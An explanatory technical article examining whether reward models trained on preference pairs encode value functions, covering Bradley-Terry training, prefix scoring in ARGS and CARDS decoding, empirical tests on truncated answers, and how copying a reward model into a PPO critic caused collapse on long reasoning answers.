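# Do reward models trained on preferences encode value functions?

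## Reward models, value functions, and what it would mean to encode one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a finished answer and outputs a single numerical score. Developers train it on preferences, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which one a person (or a language model standing in for one) preferred. A value function gives the total reward to expect from a given point in a task until the end. The concept comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and collecting rewards. For text, a value function predicts how an unfinished answer will turn out.

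Reward models and value functions are built in much the same way. Each is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number. Language models process text from left to right, so a reward model can output a number partway through an answer as well as at the end. The ordinary training loss does not guarantee that this earlier number predicts the final score. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, argues that a well-trained reward model ought to output the expected final score at every token, and therefore changes the loss to achieve this. Whether ordinary training on preferences still encodes a value function in the network depends partly on what counts as encoding.

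### How a reward model works

Reward models for language became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on preferences they collect, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. In the last step, the language model is the policy, the rule that chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word). Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for this step, samples answers from the policy and scores them with the reward model. It then makes tokens more or less likely in small steps, depending on how the outcome compares with what another network, the critic, predicted. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without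 a separate reward model.

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, divide a reward model into two parts. The feature extractor is the body of the language model. At each token it computes a hidden state, a long vector of activations that depends on that token and everything before it. The reward head, either a single linear layer or a small network, turns a hidden state into a score. With a linear head, as Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write it, the score is just a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state:

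$$r(x,y) = h_{[x,y]} \cdot w$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $h_{[x,y]}$ is the hidden state at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which closes the answer. A hidden state in the middle of an answer is computed without the words that follow it, so the EOS token is the first position where the network has the complete answer.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

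$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82 that a judge would choose the preferred answer. The loss is then 0.20. If the judge had chosen the other answer, the same scores would give a loss of 1.70, and training would push the two scores towards each other and then past each other.

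Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same loss. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning alone, and it is not a probability of success. Because both answers in a pair share a prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. One prompt's answers could all score around 10 and another's around −3 without any penalty, which matters when someone tries to read scores as forecasts across many prompts.

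The loss also does not directly constrain scores before the EOS token, because none of its terms compares those scores with anything. Training still affects the earlier hidden states, since the final one depends on them through the network's attention layers, so the body of the network may well learn to compute useful things midway.

### Return, value, Q and advantage for text

*From r to $Q^*$* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies the vocabulary of reinforcement learning to text by treating writing as a series of decisions. The state $s$ is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token added. This step is deterministic, so the only randomness is in which token the policy picks. In the usual RLHF setting, the reward is zero until the EOS token, where it is the reward model's score.

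The return is the total reward from a given point to the end. Reinforcement learning often shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, but *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) describes a factor of 1, which means no discounting, as common practice in RLHF. Without discounting, and with a single reward at the end, every prefix of an answer has a return equal to the answer's final score.

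What changes along the way is the expectation, since a prefix can continue in many directions. For a policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi(s) = E_\pi[\,r(x,y) \mid s\,], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = E_\pi[\,r(x,y) \mid s, a\,], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The value $V$ is the average final score if the policy continues from prefix $s$. The Q-function is the same average when the next token is fixed to $a$ and the policy continues from there. The advantage $A$ is the Q-function minus $V$, which measures how much better $a$ is, on average, than a token chosen by the policy.

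For text with one reward at the end, $V$ and $Q$ nearly collapse into each other. Adding token $a$ to prefix $s$ leads with certainty to the longer prefix $sa$, and no reward arrives in between, so

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(sa)$$

One number per position can therefore serve as both the Q of the token just written and the value of the prefix that includes it. (This treats the final score as the value of the finished answer, which does no harm. Strictly, the value at the EOS token is zero because no reward remains, and only Q equals the final score.) The advantage of a token is then the value at its position minus the value at the previous one. A network that had the right number at every position would hold all three quantities.

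Suppose a policy starts its answer to a prompt with prefix A half the time and prefix B the other half. The reward is 1 if the answer ends well and 0 otherwise. Answers that start with A end well 70% of the time, and answers that start with B end well 20% of the time. The value of A is 0.70, as is the Q-value of choosing A at the prompt. For B, both are 0.20. The value of the prompt is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45, so choosing A has an advantage of 0.70 − 0.45 = +0.25, and choosing B has an advantage of 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25.

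Q equals the value of the longer prefix only when the added token earns no reward of its own. PPO set-ups often include a penalty term at every token to keep the policy close to a reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues write it into the reward. Q then equals that token's term, which is known, plus the value of the longer prefix. Nikulkov moved the penalty from the reward to the policy's loss, partly so that a single network could act as both reward model and value function.

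### Whose value function?

The superscript $\pi$ is easy to drop and important to keep. In the example, suppose that the policy learns to start with A 90% of the time and changes in no other way:

| | Picks A 50% of the time | Picks A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Value of prefix A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Value of prefix B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Value of the prompt | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advantage of A | +0.25 | +0.05 |
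| Advantage of B | −0.25 | −0.45 |

The prompt is the same, but its value has risen by 0.20, and most of A's advantage has gone because the policy now usually chooses A. If a stronger language model finished the answers that begin with B and recovered in 60% of them, the value of B would change too, because a value depends on the policy that continues the text as well as on the text itself.

A value function depends on the policy, so PPO constantly retrains its value function as the policy changes. Lambert contrasts this with a reward model, which learns from comparisons. A value function learns by regression at each position, on targets that usually come from the current policy's own answers and so change with the policy. Regression teaches the network to predict an expectation. If 70% of the continuations of a prefix earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the single prediction with the lowest average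 squared error is 0.70. If the policy changes, the best prediction changes too. In *$V_0$*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this coupling a dilemma and take a different approach. Their value model receives a list of earlier prompts, with a record of whether the policy succeeded on each, and uses that record to predict how the policy will do on a new prompt.

An ordinary reward model sees only a prompt and an answer, with no description of who is writing, and nobody retrains it on fresh answers at every step. The claim that it encodes "the" value function is therefore incomplete until it names a policy, and the literature offers several. Nikulkov notes that in offline training the continuations come from whatever produced the training data, which makes the mix of writers behind the preference pairs the most natural candidate for a reward model. PPO needs the value under the policy being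 trained. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the value of a partial answer under one fixed language model, then looks for it inside that same model. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends advantages under a "prover" policy separate from the one being trained. Rafailov and colleagues work with the optimal policy for a given reward and interpret the outputs of a DPO-trained model as that policy's Q-function.

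A policy-free forecast can still be useful. Nearly any policy is unlikely to recover from a prefix that already contains a fatal error, so a score that detected such errors might rank prefixes sensibly for many policies, even while getting the actual chances of success wrong for most of them. But PPO subtracts values from returns, so values that are too high or too low can harm training in a way that a ranking test would miss.

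A value function is also defined for a particular reward. Nikulkov would ideally predict the true quality of the final answer, but the preference data do not reveal it, so he settles for predicting the reward model's own final score. A network could predict its own final score perfectly and still be wrong about whether the answer is correct, if that score is wrong. Tests on mathematics problems typically check against correctness, so they measure the accuracy of the prediction and of the final score together.

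### Promise, quality so far, and human values

A value predicts the final outcome, so it can differ from the quality of the text written so far. A flawless opening to a hard proof has low value if the policy almost never finishes such proofs, and a clumsy one with an arithmetic slip has high value if the policy usually corrects itself. Nikulkov writes that the expected final score describes the outcome after continuation, "not intrinsic prefix quality". Process reward models, which score the separate steps of a worked solution, can measure the quality of the steps instead. Lambert observes that their labels may record whether a step is correct, which need not show whether the solution is on the right path. A midway score that falls after a bad sentence could be measuring either quality or value, so telling them apart requires cases where the two differ.

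People can also mix reward and value in their judgments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models people's choices between partial sequences of behaviour as based on the reward each has already collected plus the value of the state it has reached. If text earns reward only at the end, an unfinished answer has collected none, so under this model people would choose between unfinished answers by value alone. Standard preference datasets compare finished answers, which have no future reward to predict, so their labels contain no forecasts. A value function inside the reward model would have to arise some other way.

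A value function can be defined for any reward, even a worthless one, so the term does not refer to values in the everyday sense, such as honesty or fairness. The two senses are easy to confuse. Lambert mentions that researchers first proposed reward models in their modern form to study the "value alignment problem", which is about human values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns reward functions that represent particular human values and different agents' value systems.

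### Three things "encode" can mean

The most direct claim is that the score tracks value, meaning that the reward head's output on a hidden state partway through an answer rises and falls with the expected final reward. Testing this properly requires sampling many completions of a prefix from a stated policy, averaging their final rewards, and comparing the average with the midway score. This takes a lot of compute, because even a hundred completions of prefix A would estimate its 70% with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and the test needs many prefixes.

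Researchers therefore often use a single outcome for each prefix and measure how well the score separates the prefixes that ended well from those that did not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn success has a higher score than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5. Nath and colleagues compute it for complete solutions to mathematics problems and for solutions cut off at various points.

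For unfinished answers, even a score that equals the exact chance of success can have an AUROC below 1, because the outcome still depends partly on luck. In the example, a score that gives A exactly 0.70 and B exactly 0.20 reaches an AUROC of only 0.75. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can do very well on it while being useless as an estimate of the expected reward. Pooling prefixes from many prompts can make the AUROC misleading too. A network can get a good AUROC by scoring easy prompts higher regardless of the answer, or a poor one because the Bradley-Terry loss left each prompt's scores at an arbitrary level. Comparing prefixes of the same prompt avoids both problems.

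Nikulkov uses three checks for the stricter question of whether a midway score equals the expected final score. The average gap between the midway and final scores should be zero, and the squared gap should shrink as the prefix grows. The gap should also be uncorrelated with the midway score, because a true expectation would already account for any such correlation.

A weaker claim is that value can be recovered from the hidden states, even if the head's score does not track it. The head computes a single weighted sum of the hidden state's many entries, and some other combination of them could encode value. This can be tested with a probe, a small model that learns to predict a chosen quantity from the hidden states of a frozen network and is then tested on unseen examples. Huo and colleagues use a single-layer probe to sort finished answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. A probe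 for value would instead take hidden states from the middle of answers and predict the average reward of continuations under a specified policy. If a linear head already tracks value, a linear probe on the same hidden states can succeed by copying the head's weights, so the claim about the score implies the claim about the hidden states, but not the reverse.

Probes succeed easily, because language models carry a great deal of information before preference training and the probe itself can learn part of the task. On the easier version of Huo and colleagues' tests, reward models average between 71.3% and 79.6% accuracy, but chat and base models without reward training average between 68.5% and 75.2%. The reward models' accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that preference training taught them something. When a probe finds value in a reward model, the result needs to be compared with the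 same probe on the language model that the reward model was trained from, and probably also with cruder predictors such as the prompt alone or the length of the prefix. Only the improvement over these baselines can be attributed to preference training.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the information, meaning that its final score depends on a forecast computed earlier. High probe accuracy cannot establish this, because a hidden state may contain information that later computation doesn't use. Testing the claim requires an intervention. The experimenter finds the direction in the hidden states that represents value, raises or lowers the activations along it midway through an answer, and checks whether the score at the EOS token rises or falls as predicted, and by more than it does after an equally large change in a random direction. Even then, the experimenter must rule out that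 the direction represents the quality of the answer so far, which would also be expected to affect the final score.

A reward model arguably has no use for a forecast, because the whole answer is available by the EOS token and how it might have gone no longer matters. But the network starts out as a language model, already trained to anticipate what comes next, and judging an answer as it unfolds may be an efficient way to judge it at the end. Settling the question requires measurements, and the easiest is to cut answers short and look at their scores.

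## Scoring unfinished answers with an ordinary reward model

Some researchers already score unfinished answers, because the scores can steer a language model while it writes. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, describes one way to do this. At each step, the language model lists its $k$ most likely next tokens. ARGS appends each candidate $v$ to the prefix $s$, runs the reward model on the longer prefix $sv$, and ranks the candidates by

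$$\text{LM}(v \mid s) + w \cdot r(sv)$$

Here $\text{LM}(v \mid s)$ is the language model's score for the token, and $w$ is the weight on the reward. The greedy version picks the candidate with the highest combined score, and another version samples among the candidates. Suppose $w$ is 1.5 and the language model assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Their log-probabilities differ by 0.69, so the greedy version picks the less likely token if its reward is more than 0.46 higher.

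The reward model here is an ordinary one. Khanov and colleagues train it with the Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers only, then apply it to prefixes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, work out what ought to stand in that place instead. RLHF with a penalty for leaving the base model has a known best policy, which multiplies the base model's probability of each finished answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Adding up over every way to finish the text gives that policy's next-token probabilities:

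$$\pi^*(v \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid s) \cdot E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta) \mid sv\big]$$

The logarithm of the first factor matches the language model's term in ARGS, and the logarithm of the second should match $w \cdot r(sv)$, with $w = 1/\beta$. ARGS therefore follows the best policy if the prefix score equals $\beta \log E[\exp(r/\beta)]$, up to a constant shared by all candidates. This is a "soft" value, an average of the final score that gives extra weight to high outcomes. With $\beta = 1$, prefix A from the earlier example, which ends well 70% of the time, has a soft value of 0.79, and prefix B, at 20%, has one of 0.30. Both are close to the ordinary values of 0.70 and 0.20. ARGS thus uses the reward model as a value function of the base model, although only the differences between candidates' scores have to be right.

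Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless reply. They steered a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a reward model that scored the preferred reply higher in 74.58% of held-out pairs. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts and rated the ARGS answer at least as highly as the greedy one in 64.33% of cases. The average reward rose with $w$ up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large $w$ favours short-term reward over the answer as a whole.

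The gain in average reward is weak evidence because it was measured with the same reward model that did the steering. Li and colleagues also scored ARGS answers with a second reward model. For a Mistral-7B model, ARGS raised the average from 5.05 to 8.85 under the steering reward model but lowered it from 6.05 to 2.05 under the second. GPT-4's average rating still rose, from 7.05 to 7.57. For LLaMA-7B, the second reward model's average rose too, from 1.58 to 2.94. Meaningless prefix scores would probably not produce gains that an outside judge could detect. But the scores need not be values to produce such gains, since a score for the quality of the text so far would also favour better next words. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses ARGS as a point of comparison.

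### Why the loss leaves prefix scores free

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, object that the training does not justify using prefix scores this way. They show in Theorem 1 that a reward model that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on full answers can assign any real number to any prefix.

The proof relies on the loss containing only the scores of finished answers. A prefix is never a finished answer, because it lacks the EOS token. If we take any scoring function that minimizes the loss and change only its prefix scores, to any numbers, every term of the loss stays the same, so the new function minimizes it too.

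Rashid and colleagues reach the same result by writing each prefix score as a running total of rewards for single tokens. Training settles the total for the whole answer and says nothing about how to divide it. If a three-token answer scores 2, all of these divisions fit the data equally well:

| Token rewards | Score after token 1 | After token 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
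| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5, −4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The first row is Rashid and colleagues' main example, a reward model that scores every prefix zero and every finished answer correctly. No dataset of preferences between finished answers could reveal a fault in it. In ARGS, however, it would add zero to every candidate at every step before the last, so the language model would write nearly the whole answer without guidance. They propose training the reward model on prefixes to fix this.

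### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that prefix scores can be arbitrary, but not that they are arbitrary in a trained network. The proof treats the reward model as a lookup table with a separate entry for each text. A real network uses the same weights for every text and position, so it can't easily change its score for one prefix without changing many others.

The training answers also end at many different lengths. In one standard dataset, the preferred summaries have a median length of 32 tokens and a maximum of 169 (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*). A network trained on them has to produce sensible scores at many positions, provided an EOS token is there. It could learn to compute a score only when that token appears, as in the zero example, but the loss does not require this, so some of its ability to score finished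 answers might carry over to unfinished ones.

Rashid and colleagues' own experiments suggest that some does. On summaries of Reddit posts, ARGS reached an average reward of 1.57, against −0.11 for ordinary sampling from the language model's top candidates. Part of that gap could come from ARGS choosing greedily while the baseline sampled. They scored English-to-German translation by overlap with reference translations. There, ARGS did slightly worse than greedy decoding, 29.4 against 31.7, but the difference was within the margin of error.

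The theorem also concerns only the output of the reward head. Training could put a lot of evaluative information into a prefix's hidden states without making the head's output there meaningful. The loss depends on the top-layer hidden state at the EOS token, which the network computes by attending, at each layer, to earlier tokens' hidden states from the layer below. Gradients from the final score therefore reach the earlier tokens' hidden states at every layer except the top one. An earlier token's top-layer state doesn't affect the loss, so it changes during training only because it shares weights with the rest of the network. Yet this is the state the head uses to score a prefix.

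A reward model's hidden states can carry a running judgment of an answer even when its scores for unfinished answers don't reflect it. Suppose a toy network has two entries in each hidden state, and its head outputs the second. At every token before EOS, the body of the network puts a running judgment of the answer in the first entry and zero in the second. At the EOS token, it puts the judgment in both. Every prefix then scores exactly zero, as in Rashid and colleagues' example, but a probe on the first entry would recover the running judgment perfectly. Bad prefix scores are therefore evidence against the claim that the score tracks value, but not against the claim that the hidden states encode it.

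### Scores token by token

Huang and colleagues looked at what trained reward models output along the way. They reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, with reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the scores before the EOS token were almost always negative, whichever reward model they used and whichever policy wrote the summary. They call these scores "non-valid". One summary, as scored by a 1-billion-parameter reward model, begins "Been with GF for" and ends "leave me alone?":

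| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| "Be" | −4.87 |
| "en" | −4.47 |
| "with" | −5.85 |
| "GF" | −4.99 |
| "for" | −7.04 |
| … | … |
| "leave" | −4.63 |
| "me" | −3.93 |
| "alone" | −1.83 |
| "?" | 0.24 |
| EOS | 0.65 |

The minus signs mean little by themselves, because Huang and colleagues set the zero point afterwards by adding a constant to the head so that human-written reference summaries would average zero. The 7.7-point rise between "for" and the EOS token is more informative, because the scores of finished summaries in their validation data have a standard deviation of about 1.7 under models of this size. A value function would start near the average final score for the prompt and move as the text gave evidence of a better or worse summary. To start more than four standard deviations below the final score, it would have to predict an extremely bad summary from "Been with GF for", and since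 the pattern is near-universal, it would have to make the same prediction for almost every summary.

These scores therefore cannot be used to predict the final score. They could still rank prefixes correctly, because an offset that applied equally to all unfinished text would cancel out whenever prefixes are compared at the same point, as in ARGS. Huang and colleagues do not test the ranking. They regard the reward of an answer without an EOS token as undefined and replace it with a fixed score of −1 in PPO training.

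### Cutting at the end of a thought

In the example, the score at the question mark is already close to the final one. Li and colleagues argue more generally that ordinary reward models stay accurate on unfinished answers as long as they are cut at the end of a semantically complete segment.

Cascade Reward Sampling (CARDS) finds such places by measuring the language model's uncertainty about the next token. This tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and high at the start of the next, so CARDS cuts wherever the uncertainty passes a threshold. It then scores the prefix and either keeps the new segment or generates another. This takes about 39 reward-model calls per answer, compared with 5,120 for ARGS when it scores 40 candidates at each of 128 tokens.

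Li and colleagues tested the claim with a LLaMA-7B reward model on HH-RLHF, measuring how accurate the prefix scores were and how strongly they correlated with the scores of the complete answers. Among the methods they compared, cutting at points of high uncertainty came closest to full-answer accuracy and gave a much higher correlation with the final score. A second reward model on another dataset, UltraFeedback, produced similar results. The paper plots these results but gives no accuracies or correlation coefficients in its text. Li and colleagues conclude that the prefix score at high-uncertainty cuts approximates $V^{\pi_{\text{base}}}$, the value under the base model.

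The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. A prefix is part of the full answer, so a score for the quality of the prefix alone would correlate with the full answer's score even if it predicted nothing about the rest. The correlation test also uses only one ending for each prefix.

When they generated answers and scored them at various lengths, they also found that longer prefixes tended to score higher, which counts against the conclusion. True values can't drift this way. Averaged over the base model's own answers, the expected final score is the same at every length, because increases in some answers are balanced by decreases in others. CARDS allows for the drift by raising the score a segment needs to be accepted as the answer grows. At best, then, the scores approximate values after a correction for length.

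The weaker claim, that reward models judge complete segments better than fragments, is plausible and fits Huang and colleagues' example. Li and colleagues also tried cutting at full stops, which involves no measure of uncertainty. On Mistral-7B, this gave slightly better answers (a GPT-4 rating of 7.80 against 7.66) but took more computation. A text that stops after a full sentence looks much like a short finished answer, and the reward model learned to score finished answers. Scoring a text as a finished answer is still different from estimating its value, since the first half of a correct proof is a poor answer to a request for a proof but may have a very high value.

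### Tests on truncated answers

Direct tests of prefix scores give conflicting results. The most favourable result comes from *InCo-DPO* (2025), which uses the reward model ArmoRM to score five Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, once on the first 100 tokens and once in full. The two scores have a correlation of 0.81. However, some answers are shorter than 100 tokens, so their "prefix" is the whole answer. The correlation also pools answers to all the prompts. If four fifths of the variance in both scores came from differences between prompts, the correlation would be about 0.8 even if the first 100 tokens did not help predict which of the five answers would score best.

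Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes that problem but gives much weaker results. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut both answers in HH-RLHF pairs to the same length. The preferred answer's prefix scored higher in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. They treat 100% as the ideal, which is too strict, since even a perfect value function would rank some pairs incorrectly. A fairer comparison is the 74.58% accuracy that Khanov and colleagues' reward model achieved on complete HH-RLHF answers.

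Xie and colleagues also compared the prefix scores with judgments of the prefixes themselves, using GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges. The reward models' scores agreed with these judgments more than 65% of the time at every length. The judgments matched the preference between the full answers less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. Prefix scores thus agreed better with judgments of the text so far than with the eventual outcome, as one would expect if they measured the quality of that text more than how good the finished answer was likely to be. This evidence is indirect because the judgments came from language models, not people.

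Rashid and colleagues asked two raters to look at pairs of cut-off summaries and pick the one that seemed more promising to complete. The reward model agreed with the raters 50% of the time at a quarter of the length, 43% at half and 50% at three quarters, but 80% on complete summaries. The study spread 40 examples over these four lengths and removed ties, so each figure rests on few judgments and the lower agreement on cut-off summaries could be partly chance.

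*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) measures how much the score of a worked solution to a reasoning problem changes when part of the input is removed. Removing the last steps often changes the score more than removing the question does. This counts against the idea that the score on a partial solution is a value, because the chance that a solution will end correctly depends on the question.

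The largest of these tests is also the newest. Nikulkov trained ordinary reward models on seven base models and checked how often each one scored the preferred answer higher, first at the last token and then at the middle token of each answer:

| Base model | Accuracy at the last token | Accuracy at the middle token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% |
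| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so five of the seven models are close to chance halfway through an answer. The two largest do somewhat better. The middle token usually falls mid-sentence, so these figures do not contradict Li and colleagues' claim about complete segments.

The scores also fluctuate in a way that true values would not. Successive changes in a true expectation are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up over an answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Nikulkov reports a mean squared change of 4.27 from one token to the next. If true values changed by that much throughout a 100-token answer, their average squared distance from the final score would be about 210. He measured 10.68, so most of the changes must cancel out, as noise around a steady level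 would.

The first half of an answer evidently contains much of what a reward model needs to predict the preference, so a lack of information does not explain the poor accuracy. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on answers cut to 50% or 40% of their length do almost as well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, as those trained on complete answers. In Nikulkov's experiments, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 88.9% accuracy at the middle token once he added training terms for prefixes. The ordinary head's scores mostly fail to reflect the information in the first half, but the hidden states may still contain it.

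## Starting the critic from the reward model in PPO

PPO's critic supplies a value for every prefix of every answer PPO trains on. Developers have often started the critic as a copy of the reward model, and PPO then trains the copy to predict returns. The copy's first outputs are the reward model's prefix scores, so the early steps of PPO show what happens when an algorithm treats those scores as values. How fast the copy improves, compared with critics initialized in other ways, also gives some indirect evidence about what the reward model's hidden states encode.

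### What the critic does

After the policy has written a batch of answers, PPO must decide which tokens to make more likely. The final reward can't settle this alone, because it is the same for every token in an answer. PPO therefore uses the critic to estimate each token's advantage, starting from the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prefix before token $t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the prefix that includes it, and $r_t$ is the reward at that token. The value after the last token is zero. If the critic were exactly right, $\delta_t$ would equal the token's advantage. Because the critic is only an estimate, generalized advantage estimation (GAE) also counts later TD errors, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

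$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate relies entirely on the critic's next forecast. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) explain in *Le Critique* that an inaccurate critic makes training noisier at $\lambda = 1$ but does not bias it. The critic computes $V(s_t)$ before the policy picks the token, so an error there shifts the advantage of every possible token by the same amount. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the estimates vary less from answer to answer, but it also brings in forecasts for prefixes that contain the chosen token, and errors in those can favour one token over another. A common default is $\lambda = 0.95$.

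The critic's regression target for each prefix is $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$, which at $\lambda = 1$ is simply the return.

### Why practitioners copied the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues initialized their critic with the reward model's weights in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, and Huang and colleagues did the same in their reproduction (Detail 22). Copying the weights is easy because the two networks typically share an architecture, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes. Huang and colleagues expect this initialization to improve the policy's first updates and reduce how far the policy drifts during training.

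They also point out that the copied critic initially outputs the reward model's scores, which are mostly negative before the EOS token. PPO has to train the critic to predict the return while already using its outputs to train the policy. Even so, GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries of their best 6.9-billion-parameter model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, though the model's summaries had at most 53 tokens.

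### The collapse on long answers

In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance reported that the same recipe fails when a model reasons at length before answering. The policy's outputs became much shorter as soon as training started, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell. The reward came from a rule that checked only the final answer, so output length did not directly affect it. Yuan and colleagues also found that earlier tokens had higher estimated advantages.

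They trace this to the copied scores, which tend to be lower the earlier the answer is cut. Suppose a policy's answers always earn a reward of 0. The true value of every prefix is then 0, and no token has any advantage. For a four-token answer, the copied critic outputs −4, −3, −2 and −1 before the successive tokens:

| Token | Critic's value before it | TD error | Estimated advantage ($\lambda = 0.95$) | True advantage |
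|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1 | 3.71 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | 2.85 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1.95 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The critic's score rises by 1 with each added token, so each token seems to improve the answer by 1. GAE adds up these false improvements from each token to the end. The last token therefore gets an advantage of 1, the third gets 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, and the first gets 3.71.

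Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy comes to favour early tokens and so writes shorter answers. The link between the two is easier to see by comparing two choices at the same position, stopping and continuing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, as in their experiments, and the critic's scores rise evenly from −4 to 0 over a 1,000-token solution. The first token then has these estimated advantages:

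| Choice at the first token | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once and be wrong | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Write 1,000 tokens and be right | 0.08 | 5.00 |

Stopping replaces the critic's −4 with the real reward of −1, which looks like a large gain. Continuing leads to another prefix that scores almost −4, and the real reward is so far away that its weight is practically zero at $\lambda = 0.95$. The policy therefore learns to stop, even though stopping gives the wrong answer. With $\lambda = 1$ the critic is just as wrong, but the advantage estimates favour continuing.

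Yuan and colleagues also claim that any value function can be used in the advantage estimate without biasing the policy's training. This is true of $V(s_t)$, the term GAE subtracts. But when $\lambda$ is below 1, their derivation still contains the critic's forecasts for later prefixes, and errors in those forecasts can produce the collapse they observed.

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic learns slowly on long answers, so it may not correct itself before it does much harm. In the 1,000-token example, its target for the first prefix is −4 + 0.08 = −3.92, although the answer earned 1. If the scores rose from −4 to 0 over only 50 tokens, the target would be −2.44, and the critic would move much further towards the correct value in one round. This may partly explain why training on short summaries still worked with the same starting point.

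### VC-PPO and VAPO

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes. The first, value pretraining, trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy before the policy itself starts training, with the actual return as the critic's target. The second, decoupled GAE, keeps $\lambda = 1$ for the critic during PPO but uses a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages.

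They tested it on Qwen2.5 32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples of the required reasoning format. The training problems came from past papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with some artificial ones added, and the test used the two most recent years. There was no penalty for moving away from the initial policy. For comparison they also ran GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic and compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. The main ablation, which limited the context to about 8,000 tokens, gave these AIME scores:

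| Method | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 76.6% |

The jump from 5.6% to 29.4% may reflect both value pretraining and a change in the policy's $\lambda$. The AIME scores in the third row are identical to those from a separate test in which the critic and the policy both used $\lambda = 1$. If the two sets of scores come from the same run, the policy's $\lambda$ also rose from 0.95 to 1, and that change alone would stop a bad critic from biasing the policy. No run in the ablation removes only value pretraining.

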